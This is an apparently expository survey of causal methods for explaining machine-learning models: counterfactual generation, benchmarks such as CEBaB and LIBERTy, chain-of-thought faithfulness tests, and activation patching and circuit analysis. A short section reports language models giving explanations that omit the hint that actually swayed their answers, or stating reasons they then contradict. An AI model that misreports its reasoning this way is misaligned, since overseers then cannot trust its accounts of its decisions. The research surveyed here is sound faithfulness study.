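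A realistic counterfactual image can still be wrong. Suppose half of young people and half of old people wear glasses. In one causal model, a person's background term alone determines whether she wears glasses, whatever her age. In another, people who wear glasses when young don't when old, and vice versa. Both models fit the data perfectly, and both predict that half of people would wear glasses if everyone were old. But if a young woman without glasses were old, the first model predicts that she would still not wear them, while the second predicts that she would. To choose between the models, researchers have to make assumptions about the form of the equations, for example that each background term is added to a function of the other variables.

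Bjøru and colleagues make the effect of such assumptions visible. They measure the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that changing a concept would have changed the model's output to a given alternative:

P(output would be y′ under do(C = c′) | this image, actual output y)

The idea was tested on classifiers trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "young", "glasses" and "grey hair". A program identified possible causal links between the labels from the data, and a large language model was used to determine the direction of each link. The generator was StarGAN, an adversarial network that alters a photograph to match a list of labels.

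The classifier correctly labelled one woman in the collection as young. The researchers generated four older versions of her, with and without grey hair and glasses. The classifier labelled the version with neither as young and the other three as old. According to the causal model, the probability of sufficiency was 0.121, because ageing would probably have given her neither grey hair nor glasses. If the concepts do not affect one another, the probability is 0. Allowing every set of equations that fits the data and the causal graph gives a range from 0.121 to 0.138. All these calculations use the same four labels, so the differences come entirely from assumptions about how people age.

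The researchers regard the remaining "young" label as the classifier's mistake, but it could be the generator's if the altered photograph did not make her look old.

The same doubt affects the averages. Among people whom the classifier called young, giving them grey hair had a 0.318 probability of changing the label to old, while adding glasses had a probability of only 0.002. The probability for grey hair was 0.580 among men and 0.181 among women. The classifier therefore appears to rely on hair colour, especially for men, but Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the grey-haired images were of poorer quality, perhaps because the training data were unbalanced. If the generator damaged men's and women's photographs to different degrees, that could explain some of the gap between the sexes.

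They identify another fault that could mislead an auditor. StarGAN represents age as either young or old, so when it adds glasses to someone who is nearly old and keeps the label "young", it may also make the person look younger. This small, unintended change can alter the classifier's output, and the explanation then attributes the difference to the glasses. Their generator also receives the entire original photograph as w, although the framework requires w to be independent of the concepts. They rely on StarGAN to overwrite the original concepts completely, and checked this only by looking at the results.

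### Removing a concept from a text's representation

When Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM, generators could not reliably rewrite a text so that only one concept changed. CausaLM instead changes the numbers that represent the text. The classifiers in the study used BERT, a language model that converts text into lists of numbers, and a small network that makes a prediction from those numbers.

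The researchers took a copy of BERT and trained it further on the sum

L(language tasks) + L(control concept) − λ · L(treated concept)

Each L is an error, which training normally reduces. The minus sign makes training increase the error for the treated concept, which is the concept under study. This pushes BERT towards representations from which another network cannot recover that concept. The control concept is a possible confounder, and its term keeps information about it in the representations. For the article about a politician, the treated concept could be the adjectives and the control concept the politician's identity. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the altered representations and compared its predictions with the original classifier's on the same texts.

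To check the estimates, the researchers needed texts with known counterfactuals. They made some by deleting the adjectives from film and product reviews, and others by swapping names and pronouns in sentences built from templates, so that "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became a sentence about Dan. The table gives the average size of the change in the predicted probabilities, added up over the possible labels. The "biased" rows are for data selected so that the concept correlated strongly with the label.

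| Concept | Data | Change with edited texts | CausaLM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| Adjectives | Biased | 0.634 | 0.603 |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 |
| Gender | Biased | 0.210 | 0.241 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| Race | Biased | 0.345 | 0.332 |

The estimates are close, especially for the larger effects. Preserving the control concept seems to matter. A method that removed gender without protecting anything else gave an estimate of 0.313 on the balanced data, where the true figure was 0.086. After the extra training, new classifiers could recover gender and adjectives only slightly better than guessing, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

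The comparison with simple correlation is less convincing. For adjectives in the balanced data, the average prediction differed by only 0.01 between texts with more and fewer adjectives, and Feder and colleagues take this as a failure to detect an effect of 0.397. But the 0.397 is an average of the sizes of the changes, so opposite changes don't cancel as they do in the correlational figure. If deleting adjectives lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.2 in one review and raises it by 0.2 in another, the average change is 0 while the average size of the change is 0.2. The causal concept effect as defined above also lets opposite changes cancel, so it could be near 0 here too.

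More seriously, CausaLM never runs the explained model on a counterfactual. It compares the explained model with a second classifier, which may have learned to do the task in another way. Suppose someone used this approach to measure the effect of grass on a model that is meant to detect cows but responds only to grass. The second classifier has no information about grass, so it learns to recognise cows directly. The two classifiers disagree on the 10% of cow photographs without grass and the 20% of other photographs with grass, or 15% of all photographs if half contain cows. But removing the grass would change the original model's output for every photograph that contains it, which is 55% of the total. The estimate would be far too low because the second classifier can do the task without using grass.

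Differences between the two training runs can also raise the estimate, since the method counts every disagreement as a positive amount. This may be why it overestimated the smallest effects. CausaLM most directly measures how much a classifier's predictions change when it has to learn without a concept. This change matches how much the explained model uses the concept only if the new classifier does everything else in the same way.

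### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

Large language models have since made it practical to rewrite the text itself. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one concept in a restaurant review. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The model being explained predicts a star rating for both versions, and the difference between its outputs is the estimated effect of service on the model's prediction for that review.

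The prompt depends on a causal graph that the researcher has to supply. The researcher uses the prompt to instruct the language model to hold confounders fixed. The prompt can also allow changes in mediators, which are concepts that pass on some of the treated concept's effect. To measure only the direct effect, the researcher has the model hold mediators fixed too. The two answers about Ana's income differed in the same way, since her savings stayed the same in one and rose with her pay in the other.

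Because rewriting every text is slow and costly, Gat and colleagues also tried matching, which searches existing reviews for one that has the desired service rating and agrees with the original on the other concepts. For example, "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" could match the lobster review. They trained a text encoder to place each review close to its rewritten versions and good matches, and far from texts in which the wrong concept had changed. Matching was up to a thousand times faster than rewriting, but a matched review also differs in wording, length and dish, any of which can affect the output. Averaging over ten matches reduces this problem, but rewriting was still more accurate on a benchmark of reviews edited by people.

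Gat and colleagues also prove that explanation methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, meaning that whenever such a method scores one change of concept above another, the first has the larger causal effect. They show that any method using only observed data will get the ranking wrong in some cases with a hidden confounder. The proof of the first result shows that the average prediction for an approximate counterfactual equals the prediction under a real intervention, so the result covers only rewrites that meet the paper's formal definition of an approximate counterfactual. Whether ChatGPT's rewrites meet that definition is an empirical question.

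With rewritten texts, unlike with CausaLM, the explained model itself produces both outputs. But the input may again change in unnoticed ways. A language model that makes the waiter friendly may also make the whole review more enthusiastic or correct its grammar. Comparing two rewrites of the same review, one with good service and one with bad, can help because the effects of rewriting tend to cancel. Gat and colleagues do this in their average estimate for reviews that originally had neither value. The comparison doesn't help if the language model adds enthusiasm only when the service is good.

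A different difficulty arises when the explained model is itself a language model, because such models usually choose each word partly at random. If a user asked one question and got an answer, what would the answer have been to another question? Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can simply run the model on the new prompt:

P(counterfactual answer y* | actual prompt x, actual answer y, new prompt x*) = P(y* | x*)

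On this view, the original answer gives no information about the counterfactual one. The teams of Chatzi and Ravfogel, whose work Beckers discusses, instead reuse the randomness from the original run. Their method favours the original answer and switches to a different one only if the new prompt multiplies that answer's probability by a larger factor than the original answer's.

Beckers illustrates the difference with a model that picks one of 1,000 answers with equal probability, whatever the prompt. The original answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing again under his proposal, but is certain to appear again under the rule that favours it. The model's probabilities can't determine which rule is right, because many deterministic causal models give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, as with the two models of glasses.

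Beckers treats the model's word choice as truly random, which is how people intend these models to work. Computers generate their random numbers by deterministic rules, so one could argue that the true counterfactual uses the same numbers. Beckers replies that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details, such as the time of day the program ran. His method also needs no access to the model's code.

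The dispute hardly matters for the causal concept effect, because both approaches give the same distribution of answers to each prompt and therefore the same average difference between prompts. It does matter for claims about a single answer, such as whether a chatbot would have refused this user if she had given a different name.

### Training a second model to predict the answer

Every method that generates a new input needs a generator for each explanation. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) do this work in advance by training a second network, called a causal proxy model. It learns to imitate both what the explained model does and what it would do if a concept changed.

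Training uses pairs of reviews, x and x̃, that differ in one concept. The explained model N stays fixed, and the proxy P learns by minimising a weighted sum of two terms:

CE(N(x), P(x)) + CE(N(x̃), P(x, m))

CE, or cross-entropy, penalises differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. The first term trains the proxy to match the explained model's output on ordinary reviews. The second trains it to predict the explained model's output for an edited review from the original review and a marker, m, that describes the edit, such as "the service becomes good". After training, a user can add the marker to a new review and get an estimate without anyone rewriting the review.

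A second version of the method reserves a group of activations in the proxy for each concept instead of using a marker. To change the service to good, it overwrites the service group with that group's values from another review that describes good service. Since the proxy receives no other sign that the service has changed, training forces it to store information about service in that group.

Wu and colleagues trained proxies on two kinds of pairs. One set had 19,684 pairs, made by people who edited restaurant reviews to change one concept. The other was cheaper to make and had 74,574 pairs, each matching two different reviews that agreed on every labelled concept but one. The proxies trained on human edits were more accurate, even though there were fewer of them. This fits how the method works, because a proxy learns whatever distinguishes the two texts in a pair. If reviews that praise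 the service also tend to be longer, the proxy will attribute the effect of length to service.

A change in the proxy's output is a prediction about the explained model, which still needs to be checked by running that model on an edited text. The proxy's internal organisation is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues traced how each word in one review affected the rating through the activations reserved for each concept. In the proxy, "loud" stood out for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" for service. The corresponding activations in the explained model showed no such separation. The separation therefore comes from the proxy's training and does not show that the explained model separates the concepts.

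Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original model. When they trained the second version on human edits, its score for predicting star ratings stayed within 0.03 of the original's for all four types of network they tested. After the replacement, the same system makes the decisions and explains them. This does not help explain decisions the old model already made, and the new model's explanations still depend on whether the two texts in each training pair differ only in the intended concept.

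## Do explanations report a model's real causal effects accurately?

An explanation of a restaurant-review classifier might claim that better service would have raised the predicted rating by more than a quieter room would. To check this, a researcher takes one review, obtains a version with better service and another with less noise, runs the classifier on all three, and compares the changes in its output with the claimed ones. The measured change for a single text is the individual causal concept effect:

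ICaCE = f(x̃) − f(x)

Here x is the original text, x̃ is its counterfactual and f is the model being explained. Most classifiers output a probability for each label, so the effect is a list with one number per label.

### Two ways to score an explanation

Suppose a classifier gives a review probabilities of 0.6 for "bad", 0.3 for "middling" and 0.1 for "good". With better service, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and with less noise they become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table compares these effects with an explanation's estimates.

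| Change | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service, measured | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Better service, estimated | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Less noise, measured | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Less noise, estimated | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The explanation is right about noise. For service, it gives most of the probability that "bad" loses to the wrong label.

Error distance measures how far the estimate is from the measured effect. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, used three distances, and Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, average them. For better service they are:

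- Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two lists: 0.31
- Euclidean distance, which compares both direction and size: 0.42
- Norm difference, which compares only the sizes: 0.06

The average is 0.26. The error for noise is 0, so the explanation's error over both changes is 0.13.

Order-faithfulness checks whether the explanation ranks the changes correctly. Gat and colleagues introduced the idea for average effects, and Toker and colleagues turned it into a score for single texts. For "bad", "middling" and "good", the measured effect of better service minus that of less noise is −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. The estimated differences are −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The signs agree for "bad" and "good" but not for "middling", so the score is 2/3. Guessing the signs at random would score about 1/2. If an explanation doubles every effect, its error grows but its order-faithfulness stays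 the same. The score is therefore useful for methods that rate importance on an arbitrary scale.

### Reviews edited by people

Both scores require a counterfactual text. For CEBaB, paid workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

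Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to compare several published methods, including CausaLM, with a simple form of matching, which uses a similar existing review in place of the edited one. For a BERT classifier, no method beat matching on any of the three distances. Only two methods tied with it on any distance: a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts, and a method that erases a concept from the classifier's activations.

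The comparison slightly favored matching, which used the direction of the change and predicted labels for every aspect. CausaLM had neither and can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Still, a method that needs access to a network's weights or training should do better than looking up a similar review.

### Counterfactuals from known equations

CEBaB's workers had to guess what a customer would have written after a different meal. Toker and colleagues instead generate both texts from a structural causal model whose equations they wrote themselves. One of their three datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, and its equation for a nurse's department is

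department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is a code from 0 to 3, and the departments are family practice, intensive care, psychiatry and emergency. A man with a race code of 0 and a noise term of 0.8 gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. If he were a woman, the same noise would give 1.2, which rounds to 1, and she would work in intensive care.

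GPT-4o then writes an interview from the full set of values, a template and a few facts about the nurse. To produce the counterfactual, a program changes the gender, recalculates everything that depends on it, and keeps the noise, template and facts the same. GPT-4o then writes the interview again, with no randomness in its choice of words. The same procedure gave Ana's score after a pay rise.

The explained models use the interviews to predict whether a nurse has experienced violence at work, medical forum posts to predict a disease, and personal statements to predict a job applicant's quality. The 3,247 test pairs across these datasets also show how strongly each model reacts to race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues trained three of the models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on their data and gave the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions.

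The table gives average scores for explanations of single predictions. A perfect method would have an error of 0 and an order-faithfulness of 1.

| Method | What it compares the original with | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Similar texts, according to a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Texts with similar predicted probabilities for each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
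| Approx | Texts with the same predicted values for the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence-encoder matching | Similar texts, according to a general-purpose encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pretrained matching | Similar texts, according to DeBERTa before task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | The same text, rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | The same text, with the concept erased from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

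An eighth method, ConceptShap, only ranks concepts over a whole dataset. Matching also did best at that task. In three cases that Toker and colleagues show, fine-tuned matching found all three of the most influential concepts once and two of the three in each of the other cases.

Fine-tuned matching uses a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label. It finds the three texts that have the desired value of the concept and whose activations in this network are closest to the original text's, then averages the explained model's outputs on them. Toker and colleagues suggest that the training makes the network sensitive to the features that matter for the task, so texts with similar activations are good matches. Part of the method's advantage may come from the network's similarity to some of the explained models. The error was only 0.16 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa network trained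 on the task, but it was 0.48 for GPT-4o, not much better than the 0.52 of ConVecs.

Rewriting by a language model ranked the changes no better than chance on LIBERTy, although on CEBaB Gat and colleagues had found it more accurate than matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals. Workers changed a concept by making small edits to an existing text, and language models do much the same when asked to rewrite one. A high score on CEBaB may therefore show mainly that a language model edits like a person. Editing like a person does not help on LIBERTy, where the correct counterfactual depends on equations that the rewriting model is not given.

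This criticism seems partly right. A classifier's response to a human edit is a real effect, but only of changing one aspect while the others stay fixed. LIBERTy's effects also include the consequences of the change, such as the nurse's new department. The two benchmarks differ as the 4 and the 7 do in Ana's case, and a method can estimate one kind of effect well and the other badly.

LIBERTy may also favour matching for a reason unrelated to causation. Matching compares two texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations, while rewriting compares a GPT-4o text with one that Gemini has altered, so any effect of Gemini's style on the explained model counts as an error. The choice of prompt probably also worsened rewriting's scores slightly. In a trial on the job applications, telling Gemini to hold every other concept fixed gave an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58, compared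 with 0.57 and 0.54 for the prompt that Toker and colleagues used for their main results. Both prompts did much worse than fine-tuned matching.

All of LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, which its creators list as a limitation. Thirteen people checked a sample and found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. They rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5. Toker and colleagues argue that their equations don't need to match the real world, because an explanation only has to be right about the model it explains. That is a good defence of the scores on these texts, but the reversal between the two benchmarks suggests that the ranking of methods depends on the kind of text, so it may not hold for letters or medical notes that people wrote.

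### Reasons that a model writes for itself

Language models can also explain their own decisions, and one way to score such an explanation is to see whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

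gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

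But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the size of the benefit also depends on which similar cases researchers choose, for both human and AI predictors.

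A stricter standard is that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this standard as a training target. Models can fail it badly. In tests reported in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a hint raised the rate of one wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet three of the four models mentioned the hint in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

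### Editing the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers assume that the reasoning produced the answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) describes two early tests of this assumption, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to the input, which biased the reasoning but left it plausible. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed.

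After researchers edit a free-text explanation, it is often unclear what the model's answer should be. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric, into the answer. Suppose a rubric has items worth 3, 3 and 2 points, and a model ticks the first two and gives a grade of 6. The researchers then tick the third item too and ask for the grade again. If the model uses the rubric, it should now answer 8.

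They corrected the model's structure if it was wrong and introduced an error if it was right. They then counted how often the answer followed from the structure before the edit, C(m) = y, and how often it did so both before and after the edit. The table shows averages over twelve open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

| Task | Structure they edited | Follows before | Follows after | Follows both times |
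|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking facts | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims about tables | Database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the drop from "before" to "both times", which is large on every task except the tables. They conclude that the structures influence the answers but don't reliably determine them. This drop exaggerates the problem, because "both times" adds a requirement and so can never be higher than "before". A model that always used the rubric but added up wrongly in a random 20% of cases would follow it 80% of the time before the edit and 64% both times, a drop of 16 points. Comparing "before" with "after" is fairer, and on that comparison models did only slightly worse on chemistry, about 15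 points worse on facts and programs, and better on tables.

The results for programs are the clearest sign that a model can answer without relying on its reasoning trace. The largest model's answers followed its trace 74% of the time before the edit and 17% afterwards. The program was still in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the output without the trace.

When Somov and colleagues had the models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, the drop shrank to below 3 points in most cases. They take this as evidence that much of the original drop came from difficulty in applying the rule. But with the tool, a model only has to copy the structure, so it also can't answer directly from the input. The result therefore can't distinguish a model that struggles to apply the rule from one that ignores the structure.

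It is also debatable whether a model should follow a structure after someone has introduced an error into it. Somov and colleagues told models that the structure might have changed and should take priority. This raised one Qwen model's "both times" score from 52% to 63% on chemistry but lowered it from 31% to 21% on facts. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edited structure brought the score to 73% on chemistry and 29% on facts. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This may be partly because the researchers could only correct structures that the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder questions.

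Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested free-form reasoning on 7,186 problems in seven areas, from mathematics to law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the argument opposed the model's original position. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions:

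- Stance consistency: both with and without the inserted argument, the reasoning and the answer support the same position, or the model openly explains why it changed its mind.
- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the position of the model's later reasoning or of its answer.

The twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases. Pass rates ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, they were lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%). Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. In a typical case, the model silently drops the flawed argument and gives the right answer, so a reader cannot tell from the text where the answer came from.

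Under these definitions, a model also fails if it openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because the argument didn't change that answer. Few people would call that reasoning unfaithful. Such cases can't explain most of the 49.7%, since lack of influence was only a secondary cause of failure. But the figure is still not a pure measure of misleading reasoning.

Han and colleagues also found lower pass rates in versions of two models that had received reinforcement learning in addition to training on worked examples. The rate was 46% instead of 60% for MiMo-7B, and 51% instead of 61% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct final answers, with little regard to whether the reasoning leads to them. Accuracy predicted the pass rate poorly once they adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

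Which answers a researcher counts can also change the result. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and responds properly to an edit on 48 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. It responds properly on 68% of all the questions, but a researcher who counts only correct answers will report 80%. Pan and Pan show that this difference always equals the covariance between responding properly and answering correctly, divided by the share of correct answers. The difference was 7.4 percentage points in their main experiment, which tested the model GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems.

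### What a high score shows

An explanation with perfect scores correctly predicts how the model's output responds to every change in the test, but many internal computations can produce the same responses. Any account of how the inputs affect the output will be equally accurate for both of the loan networks described earlier.

Tests that edit written reasoning have the same limit. If the answer follows an edited step, the step's text made a difference, but the model may have detected the edit and computed a new answer in a way it would not otherwise have used. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text with intervening inside the network. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of two to six made-up facts to follow. When they replaced one written step with a different one, the answer changed to the predicted alternative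 in 88% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step with those from a run in which the model had written the different step. The answer changed as predicted in 77% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that scores from text editing are upper bounds on how much a model relies on its stated steps. Part of the gap may come from the internal test, which replaced activations at only one layer at a time. Replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases, even though the whole step depended on that fact.

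## What does changing one part of a network show?

Researchers can overwrite some of a network's internal numbers as it runs, let the rest of the computation continue, and see how the output changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this when they swapped the activations at one reasoning step. Such experiments are easy to run, but the same part of the network can look essential in one version of the experiment and irrelevant in another.

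### Removing a part or restoring it

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The experimenter runs the network, overwrites the part's activation with a neutral value, and measures the change in the output. The neutral value is usually zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a randomly chosen input. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to how neuroscientists learn what a brain area does by studying patients with damage to it.

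Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run. It needs two inputs that differ in a single respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". If the Colosseum prompt is the normal or "clean" one and the Louvre prompt the "corrupted" one, the procedure is:

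1. Run the model on both prompts, saving the activations and the outputs.
2. Run one prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the other prompt.
3. Compare the new output with the old one.
4. Repeat for every part of interest.

Step 2 can go in either direction. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising, tests whether that part of the network can restore the answer "Rome". Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether changing that part destroys the answer.

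Patching every part of a large model individually is slow. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate all the effects together and needs only two forward runs and one backward run, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to each change in a part, so it is best used to choose which parts to patch individually.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

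*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes its vocabulary for these measurements from the study of causes in medicine and uses it to examine gender bias in language models. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects the disease. The aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug and an internal activation to the aspirin.

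Let y(x, m) be the output when the input is x and the mediator has the value m, and let M(x) be the mediator's normal value for input x. With 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one, Pearl's definitions are:

total effect = y(1, M(1)) − y(0, M(0))

direct effect = y(1, M(0)) − y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = y(0, M(1)) − y(0, M(0))

Consider a network with M(x) = 2x and y = x + m + x·m. There are four possible runs.

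| Run | x | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with m from the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with m from the clean run | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total effect is 5, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2. The remaining 2 comes from the product x·m, which contributes only when x and m both have their clean values. If the output were just x + m, the total effect would be 3, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

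The question of how much of the effect passes through m has two correct answers. Restoring m in the corrupted run raises the output by 2, which is the indirect effect. Breaking m in the clean run lowers the output by 4, from 5 to 1, which is the total effect minus the direct effect. Published papers may call either one an indirect effect, because the general formula in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues' *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) compares the output before and after any change to the mediator, in either run.

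### Necessary and sufficient parts

The two answers can differ by as much as the whole effect. Suppose units m and b each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is either "m or b" or "m and b". The clean input is 1.

| Experiment | Output "m or b" | Output "m and b" |
|---|---|---|
| Break m in the clean run (m = 0, b = 1) | stays at 1 | falls to 0 |
| Restore m in the corrupted run (m = 1, b = 0) | rises to 1 | stays at 0 |

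In the "or" network, m is sufficient to restore the output but not necessary to maintain it, because b alone can also produce it. In the "and" network, m is necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who only breaks parts one at a time will conclude that neither m nor b matters in the "or" network, and one who only restores parts one at a time will conclude the same about the "and" network.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that if restoring a part leaves the output unchanged, this is a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. The "and" network is a counterexample, because m carries the information, but restoring it can leave the output unchanged, depending on b.

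Restoring also tends to find parts late in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects both words, while restoring only the copying component has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that restoring finds a cross-section of the computation, a set of parts through which all the needed information passes, while breaking finds parts of the computation but may miss any that have a substitute.

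### Where does a language model recall a fact?

Most models in these studies are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates these lists using attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores some of the activations from a run on the original prompt. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its subject, with a standard deviation three times that of normal token representations. Across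 1,000 facts that the model normally completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points.

They then restored one position at one layer at a time. Restoring late layers at the position just before the answer worked well, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then. They also discovered an earlier site at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs gave at most 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6.

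Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later carries them to the end of the sentence. To test this, they restored early and later states while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. The early states lost their effect, while the later ones mostly kept theirs. Holding attention to its corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. These results are better evidence than the size of the MLP effect because they test the route the information takes.

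However, the figures for MLPs and attention come from restoring about ten layers at once. Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so the experiment doesn't show that any one layer holds the fact. The last token of the name isn't always the important one. For example, the model retrieved the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" at "Windows".

The result also depended on how the prompts were corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, swapping the subject for a similar one (such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum) instead of adding noise. The clear peak in the middle layers largely disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states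 it never normally enters, but they don't dismiss the original result. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Patching a head changes everything after it, so a large effect doesn't reveal which later parts the head acts on. Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt, saving all the activations.
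2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original value, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Record what the receiver would compute from this input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and measure the output.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and a simple rule produces it: find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

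They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before the scores are converted into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To make the altered prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

Working backwards from the output, they found three main groups of heads:

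- Name movers attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer the name movers away from John.
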